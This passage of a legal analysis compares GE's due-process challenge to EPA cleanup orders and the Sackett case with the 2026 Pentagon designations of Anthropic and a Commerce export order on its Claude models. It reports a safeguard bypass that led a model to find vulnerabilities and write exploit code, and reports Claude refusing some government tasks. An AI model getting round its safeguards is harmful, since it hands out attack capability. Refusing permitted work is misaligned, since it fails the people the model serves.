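GE responded to Tatel's argument that hardly anyone dares to refuse. It relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex Parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut the rates that railroads could charge and set criminal penalties for violations, and shareholders of nine railroads sued. The Court accepted that nobody has a right to disobey a law once without penalty in order to test it. But it held that penalties severe enough to intimidate people from going to court have the same effect as forbidding them to go.

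Tatel replied that later cases had allowed even enormous fines, as long as a person who refused to comply in good faith or on reasonable grounds could avoid them. Under CERCLA, a company pays penalties only if a judge finds that the order was proper, that the company willfully refused to comply without sufficient cause, and that penalties are appropriate. Three other federal appeals courts had already rejected the same argument about CERCLA.

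The penalties actually imposed support the court to some extent. Judge John Bates, who wrote the 2009 trial court opinion, cited one case in which a judge imposed $750 a day and no punitive damages, and another in which the fine was $100 a day. GE found two cases in which courts awarded everything the government asked for, but the defendants in both had offered little or no defense.

The weak point is the phrase "sufficient cause", which Congress did not define. GE complained that EPA had deliberately left it vague. In 1987 another appeals court thought the uncertainty serious enough to make EPA prove that a company lacked sufficient cause, at least until courts had given the phrase some meaning. Bates thought EPA's failure to publish guidance might be poor policy but was not coercion, because judges have the last word on what the phrase means. They do, but that doesn't help a company that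 has to decide now whether to refuse an order. Refusing is fairly safe for a company that can show it never owned the site, but much riskier for one with a respectable argument that might fail.

### What the compliance figures show

Between August 1982 and May 2006, EPA issued 1,705 orders to more than 5,400 companies and other parties. Rouhani found 189 refusals among 5,422 recipients, or 3.5 percent. Among the 1,638 most recent recipients, the rate was 4.6 percent. GE thought so few refusals proved that recipients were coerced. Bates thought there were enough refusals to show that companies had a real choice. Tatel suggested that most recipients might comply because they think the orders are right.

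None of these inferences is very strong, because one would expect a low refusal rate whether or not the orders are accurate. A company that complies and later wins gets its money back with interest, while one that complies and loses has paid only for the cleanup. A company that refuses and loses pays at least as much, and perhaps far more. So a company that can afford the work will usually do it first and argue later, even if it is confident that EPA is wrong.

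The same reasoning weakens GE's comparison with *Young*, because a company that complies with a cleanup order gives up an early hearing but keeps its right to a later one. The orders are hardest on a company that can't raise $4 million in the meantime. Bates accepted that an order could put some companies out of business, although GE had told its shareholders that the orders were not material to its finances. The refusals are also weak evidence about large companies, since Bates noted that very few publicly traded firms had ever refused.

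### Five proven errors

Bates also had to decide how often the orders were wrong. After more than two years of exchanging evidence, GE had proved errors in five orders, three of them among the 68 issued to GE. He took GE's rate of 4.4 percent as a fair estimate for the program and called it acceptable.

The five errors were of different kinds. At two GE sites, EPA replaced its first cleanup plan with one the companies preferred. At a third, in Rome, Georgia, it ordered a cleanup although GE had already agreed on one with the state. EPA issued the fourth order to a company that had never owned or operated the site. The fifth error became known when a company sued for reimbursement and won. GE could find no other final judgment like it.

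The estimate is probably too low. Bates counted only errors that someone other than the complaining company had confirmed, usually EPA itself by changing its mind. He excluded five more sites for lack of corroboration, which is hard to get when few orders reach a judge. In *Giving PRPs Their Due*, a commentary on the case, the environmental lawyer Bluedorn (2011) noted that companies had challenged very few of the orders in court and blamed the statute for this. In Georgia and in the case of the wrong company, the recipient could go to court early only because another legal proceeding was available, and EPA withdrew the Georgia order before the court could act. Still, GE had a strong reason to look for mistakes in its own 68 orders, so it would be surprising if most of them were badly wrong.

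Bates used these figures to apply the *Mathews* test. He found that EPA had no "special need for very prompt action", the second *Fuentes* condition, since it took years to issue an order. He still ruled for the government, reasoning that EPA issued about six orders a month to nineteen recipients, most of whom would demand a hearing, and that even a modest hearing before an EPA official would be expensive in total and correct few mistakes. The recipients had also made their case in writing, usually through lawyers.

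A government lawyer could cite this as a case in which officials could act without a neutral hearing even if the matter was not urgent. But the argument that hearings would cost too much in total depends on the number of orders. Officials who expected to halt one or two training runs a year could not claim that hearings would overwhelm them. A developer that had received no warning would also lack the protection that Bates valued most.

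### Share price, brand and credit

GE also claimed that an order causes a loss no later hearing could repair. Investors learn from the order that the company may owe a great deal of money, so its shares and brand lose value and it pays more to borrow. One of GE's experts estimated that a company that refused an order would lose $76.4 million in market value on average. There were too few refusals to measure the loss directly, so he extrapolated from how share prices reacted to the letters EPA sends before negotiations. Bates thought the figure too high, partly because it assumed that EPA would wait as long as the law allowed before suing.

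Bates nevertheless accepted that a company loses some protected property when its refusal to comply lowers the value of its shares and brand. He relied on *Doehr*, in which the Supreme Court had mentioned the damage an attachment does to a homeowner's credit. GE lost before him only at the balancing stage.

Tatel disagreed that EPA had deprived GE of property. GE had not identified any law that entitled it to a particular share price or credit rating, and its loss came from investors' reactions, not from anything EPA had taken. In *Doehr*, he explained, the attachment itself was the deprivation, because it gave someone else a claim on the house. The damage to the owner's credit showed only how serious the deprivation was. Tatel thought GE's complaint was in substance about its reputation, so *Paul v. Davis*, the case about the list of shoplifters, controlled. A company can complain of an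 official label only if the government also takes away a legal right or benefit, or effectively shuts the company out of its business.

This also defeated GE's second claim, about more frequent and less accurate orders, because GE's lawyer had conceded that the claim failed if a fall in share price was not a deprivation. The appeals court therefore never reviewed the 4.4 percent estimate or how Bates had weighed it.

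A halt order would directly deprive a developer of the use of its own computers, regardless of how investors reacted. On Tatel's reading of *Doehr*, any fall in the developer's valuation could then count toward the seriousness of the loss. If officials merely announced that a model was dangerous and left the developer free to continue, the developer would be in much the same position as GE.

GE asked the Supreme Court to review both the property ruling and the coercion ruling. *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects GE Challenge to EPA Cleanup Orders* (Vicini, Reuters, 2011) reports that GE said EPA had compelled work costing $5 billion without advance notice or a hearing. GE's claim about notice is hard to reconcile with the steps Bates described. The Justice Department replied that companies could get a hearing by refusing to comply. The Court declined the case without comment on June 6, 2011, which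 left the appeals court's decision in place but did not endorse it.

### The Sacketts' half acre

Nine months later, in *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the Supreme Court took a less favorable view of EPA orders issued under a different statute, the Clean Water Act. Michael and Chantell Sackett owned two-thirds of an acre near Priest Lake, Idaho. In the spring of 2007 they filled about half an acre with dirt and rock so that they could build a house. Some months later EPA declared that the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore the land immediately. The Sacketts thought the Act did not apply to their lot and asked for a hearing, which EPA refused.

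When the Sacketts sued, the government argued that they had to wait until EPA sued them, and the lower courts agreed. By the government's own account, the Sacketts risked penalties of up to $75,000 a day while they waited, half for the original violation and half for disobeying the order.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Scalia relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge a federal agency's final action in court if they have no other adequate remedy there. The order was final because it imposed duties, exposed the Sacketts to larger penalties and could not be reviewed further within EPA. Waiting for EPA to sue was not an adequate remedy, because the Sacketts could not start that case and their potential liability grew every day. The government warned that EPA would issue fewer orders if people could challenge them immediately. Scalia answered that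 the same is true of any agency action that courts review. He saw no sign that Congress had meant to allow "the strong-arming of regulated parties" into compliance without a chance to go to court.

That is close to GE's complaint, but the Court did not decide whether the Constitution required early review. It interpreted a statute that did not mention early review. Justice Ginsburg added that the ruling allowed the Sacketts to contest EPA's authority over their land immediately, but left open whether they could do the same with the details of the order. Justice Alito, writing only for himself, did address due process, and called the government's treatment of such owners "unthinkable" in a nation that values it. In 2023 the Court decided that the Clean Water Act did not cover the Sacketts' lot, so EPA had never had authority to issue the order.

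Two days after the 2012 *Sackett* decision, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012) predicted that the ruling might open the way to early suits under other environmental laws that did not specifically prohibit them. CERCLA prohibits them in section 113(h), so *Sackett* did not help companies in GE's position. A developer's ability to challenge a halt order early would therefore depend largely on how Congress wrote the law. If the law said nothing about judicial review, the developer could probably sue the agency on the day it received a final order, but it would still have to persuade a judge to suspend the order during the case. If Congress copied section 113(h), the developer would have to argue that the Constitution requires earlier review, and its chances would depend heavily on whether it could safely refuse to stop training.

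## The Pentagon's 2026 designations of Anthropic

GE lost because, in Tatel's view, a fall in its share price did not deprive it of anything it had a legal right to. He left open a due process claim for a company that receives a damaging official label and also loses a legal right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, made that claim in 2026, after the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) excluded it as a "supply chain risk" without a prior hearing. The Department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions under each in a different court. In August, a federal judge in California held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. About four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other statute, held that the government had not.

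### Two contract terms

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes a good relationship up to that point. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

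On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to agree by 5 p.m. on February 27. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation, that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that "This decision is final."

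The written reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

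Neither designation stopped Anthropic from training models. The export-control order that the government issued on its models that June was a separate action.

### What each statute required

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code stems from a 2010 concern about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. He does not have to notify the supplier. Lin presumed that Congress omitted this requirement because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights.

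Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the supplier more protection. The agency head must normally give notice and a chance to respond before making the determination, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. Hegseth used an exception that lets the agency head "temporarily delay" the notice if he determines that an urgent national security interest requires him to use the power immediately. The agency head must then provide notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent interest.

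| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allowed |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The government won on September 25, by two votes to one |

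Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on March 26, but her injunction did not cover the section 4713 exclusion.

### A label and a lost right

Lin found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest under the stigma-plus doctrine, which distinguishes *Constantineau* from *Paul v. Davis*. Under this doctrine, an official label infringes a liberty interest only if the person also loses a legal right.

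The stigma was easy to show because the designation officially labeled Anthropic an "adversary", the term Section 3252 uses. The government argued that the company had suffered no real stigma because its revenue grew that spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was in force by then.

Anthropic lost the right to be considered for federal work on the same terms as everyone else. Lin distinguished this from a right to any particular contract, and did not decide whether Anthropic had one. A company is not generally entitled to the government's business, but an official bar on competing for it changes the company's legal status. The government replied that some agencies had not yet complied when the injunction was issued, but Lin looked at what the orders required the agencies to do. Anthropic estimated that the orders would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

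The judge did not rule on Anthropic's separate argument that the government had taken its property. A developer facing a halt order could therefore use the liberty theory to claim due process protection if a court doubted that a training run is property. The theory would work best if the order also publicly called the developer dangerous. An unexplained order might carry less stigma, but it would be harder to defend on other grounds.

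### A mistake the company could have corrected

Lin then applied the Mathews test. She accepted that both sides could have weighty interests, since national security can be urgent, so she focused on the procedure the officials had used. Anthropic knew that the Department disliked its contract terms. But nobody had told the company that officials thought it might sabotage its own software, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

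In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's executives explained that this was impossible, and the government did not dispute it. Once a Claude model is on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Department and outside cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it. Lin called the memo's account a "core misunderstanding" that the company could readily have dispelled. She cited *Ralls*, a D.C. Circuit case about a national security order against a company's wind farms, on the value of giving a company the chance to respond.

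Her reasoning is easiest to accept on this point, because a company can correct a technical error about its own product in a letter. The security guard in *Loudermill* could have explained his job application just as easily.

By the time of the judgment, the government had mostly shifted to arguing that future versions of Claude might contain hidden weaknesses. Lin answered that the Department controls when it installs a new version, so it had time to exchange letters before acting on that risk. She also found it hard to reconcile the alleged threat with Michael's optimistic email of March 4.

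The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards or sue. Lin replied that process after the fact is enough only when there is a strong reason not to provide it beforehand, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money before officials freeze it. The yacht in *Calero-Toledo* could likewise have been moved before it was seized. Advance notice would not have let Anthropic do anything comparable. The government had also not shown that it needed to protect secrets, because it filed the whole administrative record on the public docket.

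The exclusion differed from the suspensions in *Barchi*, *Mallen* and *Homar* in another way that favors Lin's result. Those suspensions were interim measures during an investigation, whereas the letter to Anthropic took effect at once and had no end date. It gave the company thirty days to appeal, but in form it was closer to a dismissal. Officials who want to halt a training run would be in a better position if they ordered a short pause that expired unless they held a hearing, as the mining law provides.

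Lin limited her ruling, writing that officials will often be able to use section 3252 without a prior hearing. There may be a real emergency, or the target may be a foreign actor without due process rights or a hostile party that does little federal business. But Anthropic was a domestic company with substantial federal work, and the government had not shown an emergency. She also ruled for the company on other grounds, including that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public statements, so her decision gave Anthropic more than a right to a hearing.

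### Hesai and the terrorist lists

Nine days before Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit ruled on a similar complaint from a Chinese company. In 2024 the Secretary of Defense put Hesai Technology, which makes laser sensors, and its subsidiary Hesai, Inc. on a public list of "Chinese military companies". In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the listing affected a protected interest because it carried reputational and legal consequences. Listed companies automatically lose eligibility for certain government contracts and financial assistance.

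The Secretary therefore had to give Hesai notice of the unclassified materials he meant to rely on, and a meaningful chance to respond, before he finalized the listing. He had done neither, and the court held that the error was not harmless. It sent the case back so that he could do both. The Secretary may list Hesai again if its response does not persuade him.

The rule comes from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (NCRI, 2001). The Secretary of State had designated an Iranian opposition group a foreign terrorist organization, which let the government freeze its money in American banks and made supporting the group a crime. The D.C. Circuit found that the Secretary had followed the statute but violated the Fifth Amendment. Because the group had a presence in the United States, it could claim due process. The Secretary had to tell the group that a designation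 was coming, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond at least in writing, but could withhold classified evidence. The court took the security concerns seriously, so it left the existing designation in place while the Secretary completed these steps.

The court applied the same rule in 2010 to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, after the Secretary had refused to take the group off the list. It allowed an exception if the government adequately shows that earlier notice would harm the country's security or foreign policy goals. Lin read the cases together as requiring a "particularized need" for urgency, which a general reference to national security did not meet. She saw no principled difference between those lists and the section 3252 designation.

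These cases require about as much process as Eldridge had before his disability payments stopped, which an agency could complete in a couple of weeks. It is hard to argue that this is too burdensome, so the government usually has to argue that even a short delay would be dangerous.

### The April order

In March, Anthropic filed an emergency motion asking the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion during the case. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

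The comparison resembles the one Stone drew in *Yakus* between a plaintiff's loss and harm to the public. A court order of this kind decides only who bears the risk while the case continues. A developer asking a court to suspend a halt order could expect the same comparison, and its position would probably be worse if the government claimed that the model itself endangered the public.

### What the majority held on notice and due process

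The same three judges ruled for the government on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, considered separately whether skipping notice violated the statute and whether it violated the Constitution.

Anthropic's statutory argument was that the Department had wrongly claimed urgency. The majority found any error harmless, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion. On March 19 the Department had given Anthropic a further notice, along with the materials behind its decision. The company replied, but on June 3 Hegseth declined to reconsider. Katsas wrote that because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it "can no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier one.

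The majority held that the need to move quickly made it constitutional for the Department to give notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion. Katsas wrote in the opinion's summary that the due process claim failed because Anthropic soon learned of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then had "a fair opportunity to contest" it.

The harmless-error ruling is the weaker of the two. The same official who announced in February that the decision was final rejected Anthropic's response in June. *Loudermill* recognized that an employer who listens before deciding may choose differently, but an official who has publicly committed himself is less likely to. If a failed request for reconsideration always cures the missing notice, an agency can ignore the notice requirement whenever it is willing to deny reconsideration. According to MLex's *Anthropic files reply brief in challenge to US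 supply chain risk designation* (2026), the company said in its reply brief that earlier process would have let it correct errors the Department had since tacitly conceded. The majority's best answer is that by June the Department had Anthropic's full explanation and still wanted the exclusion, so another round of letters would probably have changed nothing.

*Hesai* does not directly contradict the majority. The Secretary gave Hesai no chance to respond before finalizing its listing, and the cases behind *Hesai* allow an exception for real urgency, as does section 4713. The dispute is over how much evidence of urgency a court should demand. The majority had some evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left officials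 unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Lin had found the same incidents much less alarming. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had told the Department before the exclusion that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The Department's schedule is also evidence against urgency. Hegseth had given Anthropic a three-day deadline, and the Department then allowed up to 180 days to remove its products. The Department could have sent its reasons with the ultimatum. A government lawyer could fairly reply that a ban on new uses can be urgent even if removing old ones safely takes months.

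The later process was not especially quick. The supporting materials came sixteen days after the determination, on the day the government's answer to the emergency motion was due, and the final refusal came after ninety-two days. Mallen could have waited at most ninety days for a decision. An independent grand jury had also already found probable cause against him, whereas in Anthropic's case the accuser and the decision maker were in the same department.

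### Why the definition of the risk mattered

The two courts also disagreed because they applied different definitions. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. Whether Anthropic was likely to do that depended on its intentions and technical abilities, and Anthropic had a lot to say about both. Katsas read the broader words of section 4713 to cover any supplier that may "manipulate" a product so as to deny some of its functions, whatever its motive. On that reading, Anthropic met the definition because it openly trained limits into each new version of Claude. The majority added that the Department could not keep using old versions forever.

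A prior hearing has fewer errors to correct under the broader definition, as it did for Love, who never disputed his traffic convictions. Congress can therefore make a hearing less valuable by defining the danger so broadly that the company admits the facts. The Supreme Court looked past a definition of that kind in *Bell*, but only because fault still mattered elsewhere in Georgia's law.

Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor. That gives the government more latitude than *Good*, in which Kennedy required officials to explain why a lesser measure would not be enough. The difference may be that the military was deciding whose software to rely on, and courts rarely second-guess such choices in wartime. A halt order would restrict what a developer does with its own computers, so the government could not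 defend it as a customer's choice of supplier.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about the statute's meaning. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the Act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

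She dealt only with this issue, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. She would have ruled for the company on the statute, so she didn't need to consider due process, and her silence on it doesn't show that she agreed with Katsas.

### The appeals

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. It did not disturb her judgment but held that the judgment did not control a case under the 2018 Act.

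On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

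If the full court rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading, it can decide for Anthropic without ruling on due process. If it refuses to rehear the case, Katsas's opinion will bind later panels of the court, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, and Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to review it. The section 4713 exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April without asking for an emergency stay. At both sides' request, that court put the appeal on hold to await the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The appeal concerns only the preliminary order, so the government would ordinarily need a separate appeal to overturn the August judgment, which rests on a fuller record.

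## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic lost government business because of the Pentagon's designations. On June 12, 2026, while the lawsuits over them were pending, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers within hours, and most customers did not get access back until July. The order is the closest the US government has come to halting AI training, although it covered models that Anthropic had already trained and released.

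### Three days after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

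Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When they prompted the model in a particular way, it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. An official gave Axios a similar account, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. The company wrote that it received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read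 some code and fix the flaws in it.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company, "until further notice", to get an individual license before exporting either model or transferring it to a foreign national. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The restrictions applied worldwide, and inside the United States they also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

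The Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic described the order as taking effect immediately. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans' access too.

The deadline left Anthropic no lawful way to keep serving Americans, though the government could argue that it never ordered the company to stop serving them, so part of the loss came from the company's own systems. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have worked out how to verify some of its customers, perhaps starting with large American businesses. Under *Mathews*, that is a reason to value notice even if the government was right about the danger.

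### Eighteen days of controls

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

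Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also told the government it would provide early access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of these commitments continued work it was already doing, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse to make them while its best product was off the market.

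Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests a broader power than the one he had invoked, because export law requires licenses for exports but doesn't require approval to sell a model to Americans.

### The legal route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can impose a license requirement on one company through a private letter, called an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal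 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds Lutnick cited. One was a regulation that lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis. But the letter restricted every foreigner regardless of country, including users such as a Canadian hospital, and the firm found no precedent for using the regulation that way.

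The other ground was section 4817 of the Act, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, an interagency process that includes public notice and comment identifies these technologies. The Secretary then controls the "technology identified" through that process, and may do so provisionally by telling a company that it needs a license. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one. His position is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless an earlier process had already identified AI models of this kind. It is easier to defend if the order rests on the military-intelligence regulation alone.

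Both grounds also require an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which BIS has long treated as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

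The government's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another company's model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Rozenshtein also thought some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He called the legal framework plausible but doubted it would support a ban on all foreign access.

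### Which hearing was open to Anthropic

A company that receives an order from a federal agency can usually challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Sacketts did. Section 4821 of the export law removes that option by exempting the Department's work under the law from the Act's provisions on rulemaking, agency hearings and court review (U.S. Code, *Title 50*, 2021). An exception keeps the hearing requirements for civil penalties, so a company that disobeyed could eventually get a hearing, much as GE could, but unlike GE it would also risk criminal prosecution.

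Despite the exemption, judges will usually hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their statutory powers, unless Congress has clearly barred review. These claims are harder to win than an ordinary claim that an agency ignored the evidence.

Within the Department, BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives a company forty-five days to send a written appeal to the Under Secretary. The company may ask for an informal hearing, which he can refuse. The order stays in force unless he suspends it. He must decide "within a reasonable time", and his decision is final. Here the Under Secretary, Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter his own superior had signed.

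The mining law that the Court upheld in *Hodel* gives operators much more.

| | Order closing a mine | Commerce letter to one exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Danger officials must find | Imminent danger to the public, or significant, imminent environmental harm | Under the military-intelligence rule, an "unacceptable risk" of diversion |
| Reasons | The inspector must describe the problem and the remedy | Lutnick gave none |
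| Request to suspend the order | Answer within 5 days | No deadline |
| Hearing | Within 30 days, or the order expires | Only if the Under Secretary agrees |
| Court | Federal district court reviews the decision | Exempt from the usual court review |

The export procedure lacks the definitions and deadlines that Marshall relied on, so it looks more like New York's racing law in *Barchi*, which set no deadline for a hearing. National security justifies some delays that horse racing would not, but it doesn't explain why the rules set no limit on the delay.

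Anthropic does not appear to have appealed the order. Neither of its two public statements mentions an appeal, and the government lifted the controls with nearly four weeks of the appeal period left. Anthropic also did not sue, and it publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Negotiating was probably faster than any procedure in the regulations, but it meant that no neutral person examined the evidence.

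### A customer's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion argued mainly that the Department had exceeded its powers under the Act.

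Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", such as books and films, which Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats the export regulations as having no such exemption. But section 4817 bars controls on technology that the sanctions law exempts, so the argument may be stronger against section 4817 as a basis for the order than the essay suggests.

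A customer like Legion would have difficulty demanding a hearing, because the government did not act against it directly. Legion lost access when Anthropic complied with an order addressed to Anthropic, and Tatel's opinion in the GE case suggests that a court might not treat a loss caused by someone else's reaction to an order as a deprivation by the government. The government lifted the controls a week later, so Legion no longer needed most of what it wanted a judge to do. No court is known to have ruled on the June order on any ground.

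### The defense and the criticisms

According to Sacks, whom Rozenshtein cites, the administration's case was that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Anthropic answered that other public models could do the same things. It later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit. It said the government's AI testing center agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were extremely strong. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough to recall one. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear,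 and grounded in technical facts."

Others objected more to the way the government acted. Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The think tank CEPA noted that the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before launch, and that the shutdown came within a day of a corporate complaint. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute asked whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim". A writer in War on the Rocks proposed a statute that would put the burden of proof on the government and end a restriction if officials missed a deadline, much like the mining law's thirty-day rule.

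Some critics suspected retaliation. The digital rights group EFF said the government had repeatedly singled out one company for "arbitrary, heavy-handed rules and sanctions". According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove retaliation, because Commerce had a specific report about Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but that was a request, while Anthropic's order had penalties attached.

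### How a court might have judged it

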